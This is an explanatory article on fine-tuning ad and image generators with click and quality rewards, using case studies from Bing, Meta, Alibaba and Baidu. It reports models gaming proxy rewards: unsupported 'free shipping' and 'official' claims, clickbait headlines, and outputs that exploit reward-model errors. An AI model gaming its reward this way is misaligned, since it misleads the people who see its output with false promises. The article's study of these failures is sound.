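# Fine-tuning generative AI models on performance and quality signals

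## What performance and quality signals are, and how a model is fine-tuned on them

Generative models learn patterns from large collections of examples and use them to produce text, images or other media. Developers rarely release a model after this initial training alone. They first fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. One way to do this is to score the model's outputs and train it to produce outputs that score higher. Performance signals measure what an output achieves once people see it, such as clicks, purchases or votes. Quality signals measure how good the output itself is, including whether it is accurate, fits the request, looks good and follows the rules. Developers who train on both hope that both will improve.

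Performance and quality signals do not always agree. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that writes search ads for Bing. A language model first learned to imitate human-written ads and was then trained to raise the predicted click rate of its own ads. The predictions came from a second model trained on more than 200 million records of ads that users had or had not clicked. The researchers also listed phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site", and counted a violation when an ad used one without support, for instance when the phrase appeared neither on the advertiser's web page nor in the advertiser's own ad. Training without a penalty for violations raised the predicted click rate from 0.290 to 0.357, but it also raised the share of ads with a violation from 7.42% to 84%, and almost every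 ad contained words like "official" or "free". With the penalty, the predicted click rate was 0.312 and the violation rate was 0.49%.

The 84% may partly reflect how the researchers compiled the phrase list. They did so partly by searching for the common words that most raised the predicted click rate, so a model trained to raise that prediction was likely to use phrases from the list often. Still, the model trained only on clicks learned to make promises, and the click score didn't measure whether they were true. The version with the penalty was more honest and still gained real clicks, raising clicks per results page by 1.31% over the stronger of two baselines in a live test on Bing.

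### Signals and the things they stand for

A performance signal is a score for what an output achieves once an audience sees it. The most common one in advertising is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared. The next is the conversion, the action an advertiser wants after the click, usually a purchase.

A quality signal is a score for how good the output itself is, which a person or a program can assign by inspecting the output alongside the request. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023), a survey, found researchers working on faithfulness to the source, fluency, relevance and diversity as well as on performance. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a working ad-writing system at the Chinese search company Baidu whose quality score covers length, format, relevance, factual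 correctness and the risk of breaking advertising rules. For a code model, the obvious quality signal is whether the program passes its tests.

Performance and quality signals overlap somewhat. Relevance counts as quality, yet relevant ads also attract more clicks. A chat user's thumbs-up is a performance signal, since it records a reaction, even when the user gave it because the answer was correct. The two kinds differ in where the score comes from, which matters because an audience can reward something it cannot check.

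Both kinds of signal usually serve as proxies, measurable scores that stand in for what the developer wants. For example, a shop that advertises kettles wants customers who buy one and stay happy with it. Satisfaction is hard to record, so the shop counts purchases. Purchases are rare, so the ad system counts clicks. If an ad appears 1,000 times and brings 20 clicks and one sale, a rerun could easily bring four or five more or fewer clicks by chance, and could bring no sales or three. The sales count is therefore much noisier relative to its size. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, give this reason for training Meta's ad writer on click-through rate, which they acknowledge is a proxy for the conversion rate. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's shopping platforms, defend the same choice in *CTR-Driven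 Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* because a customer has to click before buying.

That is true, but some clicks don't lead to purchases, and customers regret some purchases. An ad that falsely offers free shipping gets clicks, but it may lose sales at the checkout and leave those who do buy feeling cheated. The score used in training is also usually a prediction of clicks, learned from old ads, because the model produces far too many drafts to show to real people and many of them are bad. Baidu's system predicts conversions per time shown (CTCVR), which is closer to the sale but still a prediction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human judgements, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Training too hard on a proxy leads to overoptimisation, where the proxy keeps rising after the results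 have stopped improving.

### How a generator makes an output, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts.

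Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights again, rather than adding rules or a list of approved ads. After training on clicks, the model is more likely to write "free" in response to the same prompt. Small shifts like this can add up to a large change in behaviour. In one of Lambert's examples, a model that has had only its initial training is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, senators and calendar trivia. A fine-tuned model names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

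Many image generators work by diffusion. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes a fixed process that gradually adds random noise to real images until only noise remains. The model learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the text prompt, so that the rough composition emerges before the details. Fine-tuning changes the weights of the network that carries out these steps.

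In both cases the model makes a long series of small choices and then receives one score for the whole. *POCA* (2026), a method for training image generators to render text, sets the reward to zero at every denoising step except the last. A click on an ad likewise does not show which word led to it. Training methods differ in how they turn one score into many small adjustments.

### The objective

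Most of these methods pursue some version of a single goal, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use to tie together their survey of the field. In slightly simplified notation:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is a prompt, such as a product page, and y is an output the model produces for it.
- π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to output y for prompt x.
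- r(x, y) is the reward, the number that training tries to raise.
- E is an average over the training prompts and over the outputs that π itself produces.
- π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as π favours outputs that π₀ would seldom produce.
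- β, which is zero or more, sets the price of moving away. Multiplied by the divergence it gives the KL penalty.

The best model under this objective has π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β lets it move further from the reference model toward outputs with higher reward. Suppose only two ads are possible, a plain one with reward 1 and one promising free shipping with reward 2, and the reference model writes the second 10% of the time. The best model writes the free-shipping ad 23% of the time with β = 1, 86% with β = 0.25, and 100% with no penalty.

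The KL penalty measures only how far the model has moved from the reference model, so it penalizes improvements in accuracy as much as declines. It discourages false promises only to the extent that the reference model rarely made them. Developers therefore add penalties for particular faults. Meta's ad-writing model, for example, tended to write long ads, so Jiang and colleagues also penalized length. Others omit the KL penalty, as Wang and colleagues report of the recipes for two recent reasoning models, OLMo 3 and Magistral. Magistral is trained only on problems whose solutions a program can verify, which leaves less room for the reward to diverge from the goal than when the reward comes from a click predictor.

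The reward r is one number, so a developer with a click score and an accuracy score has to combine them. Google's *Generative model fine-tuning based on performance and quality*, a patent on image generators, describes the simplest method, a weighted sum.

### Four ways to train on scores

Supervised fine-tuning, the oldest method, trains a model to imitate a set of good outputs by raising the probability of every token in them. Scores can be used to choose these outputs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two sales pitches for each product and showed them to 20 simulated customers, each a language model playing a different character. They then trained the model on the pitches that the majority preferred and discarded the others. The method is stable and takes little compute, but it discards much of the information in the scores and the rejected outputs. A pitch that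 wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0, and the model learns nothing from the losing pitches about what to avoid.

**Reinforcement learning with a reward model.** Here the model learns by trial and error from scores on its own attempts. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), "policy" being the field's word for the model in training. First comes the reward model, which learns to score outputs, typically from pairs in which one output beat the other. It treats the chance that output A beats output B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then a loop begins:

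1. The model writes outputs for a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. Another network, the value model, estimates the reward to expect at each point in the text. The advantage is how far the result exceeds that expectation.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest.
4. A clip limits each update. If the limit is 0.2, training gains nothing by raising a good token's probability beyond 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the text.

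The KL penalty is usually subtracted from the reward at each token. Training this way takes a lot of memory, because four models have to be loaded at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model. It can improve results, though. Jiang and colleagues started with a model that imitated curated ads and trained it further with PPO on predicted click performance. In a ten-week A/B test, they randomly assigned nearly 35,000 advertisers to one model or the other, and those with the PPO version had a CTR 6.7% higher. With a p-value of 0.03, the size of the gain is less certain than such a large trial might suggest.

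**Comparison within a group.** Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does away with the value model. For each prompt the model produces a group of outputs, 64 in the original work, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four ads with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and every token in an ad receives that ad's advantage. The KL penalty is a separate term and doesn't affect the advantages. Rewards of 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42 produce the same four advantages, so trivial differences in reward can cause as large an update as meaningful ones. For this reason, OLMo 3 doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

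The same procedure works for images. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes it for diffusion models. Each denoising step counts as an action, the model generates a group of finished images for one prompt, and each image's advantage weights the steps that produced it.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** This method skips the separate reward model and learns straight from pairs, each with a preferred output A and a rejected output B. It rests on the exact solution above. If the best model is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), then the reward must equal β · log(π/π₀) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two outputs for the same prompt that quantity cancels, and what remains goes into the formula for one output beating another:

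loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)) ] )

Lowering the loss raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the reference model. Chen and colleagues build their pairs from live tests on Alibaba's platform. When a generated product title gets a higher CTR than the human-written one, the generated title becomes A and the human title B. They chose DPO because click data arrives late and is too noisy to train a reliable reward model.

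The drawback is that the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. PPO and GRPO score fresh outputs from the current model at every round. *DeepSeekMath* measured the benefit of fresh outputs by training a model simply to imitate correct answers, once with answers sampled from the starting model and once with answers from the model as it improved. The two methods performed about equally early on, but fresh samples gave clearly better results later. A program can check every new answer in mathematics, but no such check exists for an ad's clicks, so training on fresh ads means relying on a click predictor, which has the weakness seen in the Bing system.

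### When neither model is better

With one score, ranking models is easy. With two, some pairs of models have no ranking. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one. The models that no other available model dominates form the Pareto front. Here are three invented ad writers:

| Model | Click-through rate | Ads with only accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
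| A | 2.0% | 99% |
| B | 2.6% | 91% |
| C | 1.8% | 95% |

A dominates C, so anyone who cares only about these two signals has no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since B gets more clicks and A makes fewer false claims, so both lie on the front. The choice between them depends on how many clicks someone would give up to reduce false claims, which can't be determined from the table.

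The Bing results follow the same pattern. The model trained with the phrase penalty dominates the imitation model it started from, with a higher predicted click rate and fewer violations. It does not dominate the model trained without the penalty, which is on the Pareto front because it has the highest click rate of the three, even though it breaks the rules 84% of the time.

The front also depends on which signals are included. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft measured how closely each model's ads matched the human-written ones, and the imitation model scored higher, 44.6 against 43.4. Including that score puts the imitation model back on the front, although human judges rated 92.9% of the other model's ads good overall, compared with 90.9% of the imitation model's.

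## Turning clicks into a training signal

For each ad, a platform records how many times it appeared and how many people clicked. Wording is only one of several things that affect these counts. People click on restaurant ads and property ads at very different rates, a good photo helps any text, and any text does better with people who already want the product. A model trained on raw click rates could learn that pizza is a better subject than mortgages, which wouldn't help it write better mortgage ads. Developers have to separate the effect of the words from these other factors, then decide how much to trust the resulting estimate.

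Meta's ad-writing model, AdLlama, illustrates each step. Jiang and colleagues tested it in early 2024 and described it in July 2025. They built it on Llama 2 7B, an open model that is small and old by current standards. It is part of a tool called Text Generation. When an advertiser types an ad, the model suggests rewrites, which the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore. One ad can run with up to five versions of its text.

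### Seven million pairs

Meta had a source of comparisons before it launched the tool. Advertisers could already enter several texts for one ad, and Meta's system would try them out while keeping the image, title and targeting the same. From these results, Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views on Facebook. They paired texts from the same ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs of human-written texts.

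Pairing removes differences between products, such as pizza and mortgages, because both texts in a pair sell the same thing with the same picture. But Meta's system shows better-performing versions more often, so the two texts may have reached different kinds of people or run on different days. Only a randomised test, where chance decides which text each viewer sees, would rule that out.

A reward model then learned to score texts from these pairs. For one pair, the loss is:

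loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

Here w is the text with the higher click rate and l is the other one. The formula uses the Bradley-Terry model, the rule from the first section for the chance that one output beats another. The loss is 0.69 if both texts get the same score, 0.31 if w scores one point higher, and 1.31 if w scores one point lower. Training lowers the average loss, which pushes the scores of winning texts above those of losing ones.

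The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the reward ranks texts without predicting a click rate. Jiang and colleagues also tried training a model to predict each text's click rate directly. It was worse at ranking similar texts, the ability needed to choose between two rewrites of one ad.

On pairs not seen in training, the reward model scored the text with the higher click rate above the other about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

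### How much of the click data is chance

The 57% score is low partly because some of the labels are wrong. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, roughly the average rates in Meta's later test, and each gets 2,000 views. On average they collect 62 and 66 clicks. Chance typically shifts the difference between the two counts by about 11 clicks in either direction, so the expected lead of four clicks often disappears. The better text comes out ahead only about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Otherwise, the pair enters the training data with the wrong text marked as preferred.

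The size of the chance effect follows from a standard formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and n is the number of views each text gets:

standard error of the gap = √( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / n )

With 2,000 views each, this is 0.56 percentage points, almost three times the true gap of 0.2. The error shrinks with the square root of the views, so accuracy improves slowly:

| Views of each text | Chance that the better text has the higher measured rate |
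|---|---|
| 100 | 53% |
| 500 | 57% |
| 2,000 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 79% |
| 62,000 | 98% |

Each text needs about 62,000 views before the gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Larger gaps need fewer views, but at 2,000 views each, a text competing with the 3.1% one would need a true rate of about 4.3% to pass the same threshold, and two rewrites of one ad probably seldom differ that much.

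This noise limits any reward model's measured accuracy. If every test pair were like the one above, a model that knew the true rates would agree with the recorded winner only 64% of the time. A model that picked the truly better text 75% of the time would score 57%, because 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.57. Meta's pairs vary in their gaps and view counts, so 75% is only an illustration.

Wrong labels don't ruin the training as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Over many pairs like this one, the loss is lowest when the better text scores about 0.58 higher, since σ(0.58) ≈ 64%. With 62,000 views of each text, the best gap would be about 3.8, even though the true click rates haven't changed. A pair records only which text won, not the margin or the number of views, so the reward mixes up how much better a text is with how much data is behind the comparison.

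Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used cleaner comparisons, from randomised tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Each test showed readers different headlines for the same article and image. Jung and An took the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each test and kept it only if the difference in clicks was statistically significant. A language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on click records, picked the winner in 86.5% of 2,892 pairs from a later period. The same model got 53.7% when simply asked which headline a reader would click. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger commercial model, got 72.1% when asked, and a fine-tuned model with only 0.6 billion parameters got 83.2%.

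The gap between 86.5% and Meta's 57% comes at least partly from the choice of pairs. Jung and An dropped pairs with close results, while Meta's 2,000-view rule kept many of them. When the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model had to pick the best headline from each full set, including headlines with close results, it succeeded 46% of the time. The sets averaged a little over four headlines.

Jung and An also compared different kinds of label. Training on the number of clicks and views for each headline gave 87.4% accuracy, too close to 86.5% to count as an improvement, but training only on wins and losses gave lower accuracy. The models that were asked to judge headlines also had preferences that didn't match readers' clicks. The 8-billion-parameter model, for example, favoured headlines with a question mark, which readers clicked less often. Training on such judgements instead of click records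 would have taught a model the wrong idea of what attracts readers.

### Training the writer and choosing when to stop

With the reward model in place, Jiang and colleagues ran PPO on a model that already imitated curated ads. They maximised the average of:

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

The last term, the length penalty, subtracts α for each token of the text y. Neither penalty depends on what the text means, so both are small for a short, ordinary sentence about the wrong product.

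PPO reliably raised the reward score, but after a certain number of training steps the model began to write irrelevant or repetitive ads. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to overoptimisation, with PPO exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They dealt with it by choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. To choose it, they scored the same outputs with a second reward model, trained on a different portion of the click data, and used a small set of human comparisons.

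The second reward model helps because two models trained on different data make partly different mistakes. An increase in a text's score is probably related to clicks if it appears with both models, but probably not if it appears only with the model used in training. But both models learned from clicks, so if people click on empty promises, both will score them highly, and only the human comparisons could catch the problem.

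Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, measured how quickly the two scores diverge. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, a language model revised ad texts, guided by a Bradley-Terry ranker trained on past A/B tests. A second ranker, trained on other tests, also scored each revision. The first revision raised the guiding ranker's score by 0.32 and the independent ranker's by 0.36, enough for the revised text to win about 57% of comparisons with the first draft. After a second revision, the gain over the first draft was 0.33 on the guiding ranker but only 0.22 on the independent one. After a third, the gains were 0.28 and 0.16. The researchers therefore revised only once in their live tests.

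### AdLlama's live test

The A/B test of AdLlama against the imitation model ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues measured the click-through rate of all the ads that each advertiser created during the test to prompt an action, such as a click or purchase. These ads could include some whose text the advertiser had written alone.

The 6.7% gain in click-through rate was a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). The figure comes from a regression that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click rate, industry, budget and other traits. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be small.

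The unadjusted gain is larger, at 13%, with a smaller p-value of 0.0046. Total clicks divided by total views is 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama. Advertisers with many views dominate these totals, and one group may by chance contain more of the naturally successful ones. The regression adjusts for how well each advertiser was already doing, so 6.7% is the safer estimate. The 13% is at the top end of the regression's interval, so the two results are compatible, but the size of the effect remains fairly uncertain.

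Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that advertisers liked the suggestions more. But the extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could have raised the click rate even if the texts were no better. The experiment can't separate the two effects because each advertiser received the whole package.

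The test did not measure the quality of the text. The advertisers' choices offer some indirect evidence, since advertisers would presumably reject irrelevant ads. But they have less reason to reject an exaggeration that flatters the product, and the people who see the ad have no say before it runs. Jiang and colleagues accept that clicks are not enough. They call for training on several objectives at once and mention creativity, following an advertiser's instructions on matters such as tone, and variety across the platform. They also suggest weighting a text's click rate by the chance that an advertiser would choose it, so that the reward would reflect the advertiser's judgement.

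### Weighting the evidence at Alibaba

CTOP, Chen and colleagues' method for writing product titles on Alibaba's shopping platform, uses DPO and has no reward model, so it handles noise in the pairs themselves. The researchers first ran plain DPO on 50,000 pairs from live tests. In a new A/B test, the resulting model's titles beat the human-written ones for only 42.1% of products.

They suspected that many of the wins were luck, because most products got few page views in two weeks of testing. To check, they trained separate models on pairs from products with different amounts of traffic, then tested each on a set of pairs with plenty of views. Products with more traffic gave better labels. The model trained on products with at most 100 page views favoured the right title 52.3% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the model trained on products with 100 to 500 views and 57.6% for the one trained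 on products with more than 500.

Chen and colleagues changed both the titles and the training. When they drew titles at random from the model, the share that beat the human title fell from 41.0% to 25.9% as they asked for more titles per product. They replaced this with a method that finds successful titles for similar products and writes each new title in the style of one of them, which kept the share near 50%. They then tested 1 million titles for 200,000 products on 5% of the platform's traffic, and ran an identical copy of the test in parallel. This gave them 500,000 winning pairs. Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by a weight:

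weight = gain × confidence

- Gain is 2.5 times the title's lead over the human title, divided by the largest lead that any title achieved for the same product. If three titles lead by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points, their gains are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5.
- Confidence is 1 if the title also beat the human one in the parallel test, and 0.5 if it did not.

They compared the versions in two-week A/B tests against human titles, on 1 million products that they had not used in training:

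| Training on the new pairs | Products where the generated title won | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO weighted by confidence | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| DPO weighted by confidence and gain | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Most of the recovery from 42.1% therefore came from better titles and ten times as many pairs, before any weighting. The weights added another 4.2 points, but they are fairly crude. A title with no real advantage that wins once by luck has an even chance of winning again, so the parallel test catches only about half of such titles, and even those keep half their weight. Gain compares titles only within one product, so a product's only winning title gets the full 2.5 even if its lead is tiny.

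Since late 2024, the deployed system has raised click-through rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02% over human-written titles, across all of the platform's traffic. That is about a quarter of the gain in the two-week test. AdLlama's larger 6.7% gain is not directly comparable, because Meta measured its model against another model, not against people as Alibaba did. Alibaba's training weights contain no score for accuracy. Alibaba prompts the model not to invent prices, promotions, shipping terms or endorsements, but training favors whichever title in a pair won more clicks.

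### Why developers rarely train on sales

Comparing texts by sales takes far more data than comparing them by clicks. If 2% of the people who click go on to buy, the same two texts, with click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, produce sales on 0.062% and 0.066% of views. At 2,000 views each, both average a little over one sale. For the gap to equal two standard errors, each text would need about 3.2 million views, roughly fifty times as many as for clicks. Sales also arrive later, sometimes long after the click, so a model trained on them learns from older data.

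*Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) compares these options in Pinterest's ad system. Its model picks which ads to consider showing and does not write them, but the problem with the labels is the same. Training on conversions gave unstable results because there were too few of them. With training on views, more of the chosen ads survived the later stages of selection, but users engaged with them less. Clicks weighted by duration gave the best balance. This weighting keeps the large number of clicks but gives less credit to a visitor who leaves at once, so it should move the signal somewhat closer to real interest.

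Another approach is to train one network to predict both clicks and purchases, so that the plentiful click records can inform the estimate for rare purchases. Wang and colleagues at Baidu did this, and their system raised conversions per view by 9.19% in live use.

### Deployments reported in 2026

AdLlama learned from a fixed set of old, human-written ads, which Jiang and colleagues call a limitation because the model got no feedback on how its own ads performed. Baidu's *Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the longer description beneath a search ad's title. It updates its click predictor daily with new logs and adds the predicted click rate to two quality scores, one for consistency with the advertiser's web page and one for useful knowledge. The model drafts a description, receives written criticism from the quality judges, and revises it.

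In a live test covering more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million ad views, Interactor raised ad revenue by 0.74%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13% to 1.40%. Unlike Meta's test of AdLlama, this one included a quality check. Human raters graded 400 new descriptions and 400 old ones, and gave their top grade to 7 percentage points more of the new ones. The older production model was already trained on the same kinds of reward, so the gain probably comes more from drafting and revising than from using clicks. Baidu has used Interactor for most of its search ad traffic since late May 2026.

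Lee and colleagues at Meta used click data only to train the ranker, which guided the writing and helped choose which texts to test. They did not change the text generator's weights. In their main experiment they tested 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by humans and 40 by a language model, on 5.1 million people. The ranker predicted the winner poorly. The email it ranked first finished 43rd, and its top ten included none of the six emails that beat the best human one, though its top 30 included five of them. The best email, which the ranker had placed 19th, had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human email.

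That last figure needs care because the language model had 40 attempts and the humans had 10. All six of the top emails came from the model, but six emails drawn at random from the 50 would all be the model's about a quarter of the time. At most half of the model's emails beat the average human one. The 45.1% margin is still too large to attribute to luck in a test of this size, and two smaller experiments found margins of 46.7% and 36.2%. The method appears to work by producing many varied drafts and using a live test to find the rare good one. A model like AdLlama, whose suggestions go to advertisers untested, has to be good more consistently.

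Other companies report gains from rewards that mix clicks with other scores. *Beyond Quality* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write ad headlines for the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, with rewards for predicted clicks, faithfulness and variety. It raised click-through rate by 1.4% and a measure of value to advertisers by 4.0%. *MAPS* (2026) describes a system, trained with GRPO on several rewards, that writes scripts for personalised video ads on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. In live tests, it increased revenue per user, click-through rate, and the share of clicks that lead to a purchase or other conversion.

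It is often hard to tell how much of such a gain comes from training on clicks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, tested the parts of their system separately. They write headlines for a Baidu news and video feed with more than 100 million daily users. Their reward model learned from 8 million pairs in which one headline had a significantly higher click rate, and it also takes account of features such as length and punctuation. The generator writes several headlines for each item, and a separate program chooses which one to show. Compared with the original headlines, the results were:

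| System | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Generator trained by imitation, no selection | −1.50% |
| Generator trained by imitation, with a simple selector | +1.37% |
| Generator trained on the rewards, with the same selector | +2.28% |
| Generator trained on the rewards, with a selector that uses live feedback | +2.57% |

The selector added almost three percentage points, and training the generator on rewards added about one more. Comparing only the finished system with the original headlines would not have shown how much each change contributed.

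The researchers also take a 0.87% rise in the time users spent reading and watching as evidence that the headlines were not clickbait. This evidence is weak because clicks rose by more than time did. If the figure is each user's total time, people may have spent slightly less time on each item they opened.

An offline experiment tested the danger of clickbait more directly. The researchers removed the full reward's penalty for headlines that are unsafe or don't match the facts of the item, then trained again. The predicted click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, the highest among models trained with at least one quality or variety term. An automatic measure of whether the headlines followed from the content fell from 80.17 to 47.32.

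## Turning judgements of quality into a training signal

Baidu's researchers could see their headlines turning into clickbait because a separate program checked whether each headline followed from its article. Platforms record clicks automatically, but they don't record whether an ad is true, so a developer who wants to use truth as a training signal has to build a scorer for it. The usual options are to write fixed rules, train a classifier on examples of faults, train a reward model on human comparisons of outputs, or have a language model grade each output against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

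Suppose a product page describes a 1.7-litre kettle that boils in four minutes and has a one-year guarantee, and a model writes two ads for it:

- Ad A: "Tea in half the time, from a kettle guaranteed for life."
- Ad B: "1.7-litre kettle. Boils in four minutes. One-year guarantee."

Ad A reads better, but the page doesn't support either of its promises. Whether a scorer notices depends on how the developer built it.

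### Fixed rules

A rule is a short program that reads the output and returns a number, such as 1 if an ad has fewer than 90 characters and 0 otherwise, or a count of banned phrases. Rules take almost no compute to run and always give the same answer. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as precise, but they work only for requirements that a program can verify. A rule that allows the word "guaranteed" whenever the product page mentions a guarantee would pass ad A, because the page does mention one.

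A rule can also fix one fault and make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on a reward model's score minus a length penalty, much like the one in AdLlama. The lower of the two penalties tested took four points off an answer's score for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident. Fewer were correct on open-ended trivia questions, though accuracy on a multiple-choice test held steady. Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

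### Classifiers trained on labelled faults

Some faults, such as an armchair that floats above the floor, are easy for a person to see but very hard to write a rule for. A classifier learns to spot them from labelled examples. It takes in the generative model's output and returns a probability for each label.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback*, built one for the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their image generator kept the real photograph of a product and painted a new background around it. Many of the results were unfit to publish, so the researchers needed a definition of "usable" that annotators could apply consistently. They gave each image one of five labels:

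- Space mismatch: the product sits in an impossible position, for example floating.
- Size mismatch: the product is the wrong size for its surroundings, such as a massage chair smaller than a cabinet.
- Indistinctiveness: the product is hard to make out against the background.
- Shape hallucination: the background adds something to the product, such as legs or a pedestal.
- Available: the image has none of these faults.

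People with advertising experience labelled 1,058,230 images this way, recording only the most serious fault when an image had several. The classifier's inputs were the generated image, the original product photo, the product's caption, a depth map and a map of the most eye-catching areas. In a test on 1,000 images, 86% of the images it passed were usable, and it passed 85% of the usable ones. The probability it gave to "available" was then the signal for fine-tuning the generator.

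The labels are the main expense, since the classifier takes little compute to run. The classifier misses any fault that isn't on the list. A dull picture counted as usable, and the generator drifted toward plain, repetitive backgrounds when the researchers trained it on this score without any constraint. For the kettle, a classifier would catch ad A only if its labels included false claims and its input included the product page.

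Du and colleagues also had people inspect the images, and the inspectors' pass rate rose less after fine-tuning than the classifier's did. The classifier passed 56.4% of images before fine-tuning and 85.5% after, a rise of 29 points. The inspectors passed 70.1% and 86.3%, a rise of 16 points. The classifier's rise was larger because it was too strict with the original generator's images.

More attractive images were not necessarily more usable. When the researchers trained the generator only on ImageReward, a model of people's general visual preferences, the share of images that the classifier passed fell to 31.5%. The backgrounds became more attractive but so detailed that they obscured the product.

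The standard metric for image generators was no better a guide. Fréchet inception distance (FID) feeds a set of generated images and a set of reference images through an image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and compares the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers vary within each set, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID is better. JD.com's final generator scored 16.26. Another version scored only slightly worse, at 18.52, even though its images had degenerated into strange, uniform textures and advertising practitioners ranked it much lower. Du and colleagues attribute this small gap to the product photo, which is the focus of the image and identical in every version. Training also needs a score for each image, but FID only scores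 a whole set, and it doesn't directly measure errors such as a floating armchair.

### Reward models trained on human comparisons

People find it hard to list everything that makes an ad pleasant to read, but they can usually say which of two ads they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices with the same loss that Meta used for clicks, except that a person picks the winner. The model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. As with Meta's model, only the difference between two scores matters.

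Running the model takes little compute, but collecting the comparisons is expensive. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators an average of $25 an hour to compare pairs of chat answers on five criteria and explain each choice. Each pair took about 12 minutes and cost about $5, or roughly $11,000 for all 2,205 pairs. A quick choice without reasons would cost much less.

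Accuracy varies a lot between reward models. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on pairs of chat answers where people had a clear preference. A publicly available model picked the answer people preferred 57% to 71% of the time, depending on the subject, and a proprietary one did so 72% to 88% of the time. Each subject had only 120 to 376 pairs, so these figures could be off by several points.

For images, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, compared specialised reward models, general commercial models and their own scorer, which writes a rubric for each prompt before grading. The table shows how often each one chose the image that people preferred:

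| Scorer | MMRB2 test | GenAI-Bench test | GenAI-Bench, verified pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, reward model | 55.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| HPSv3, reward model | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |
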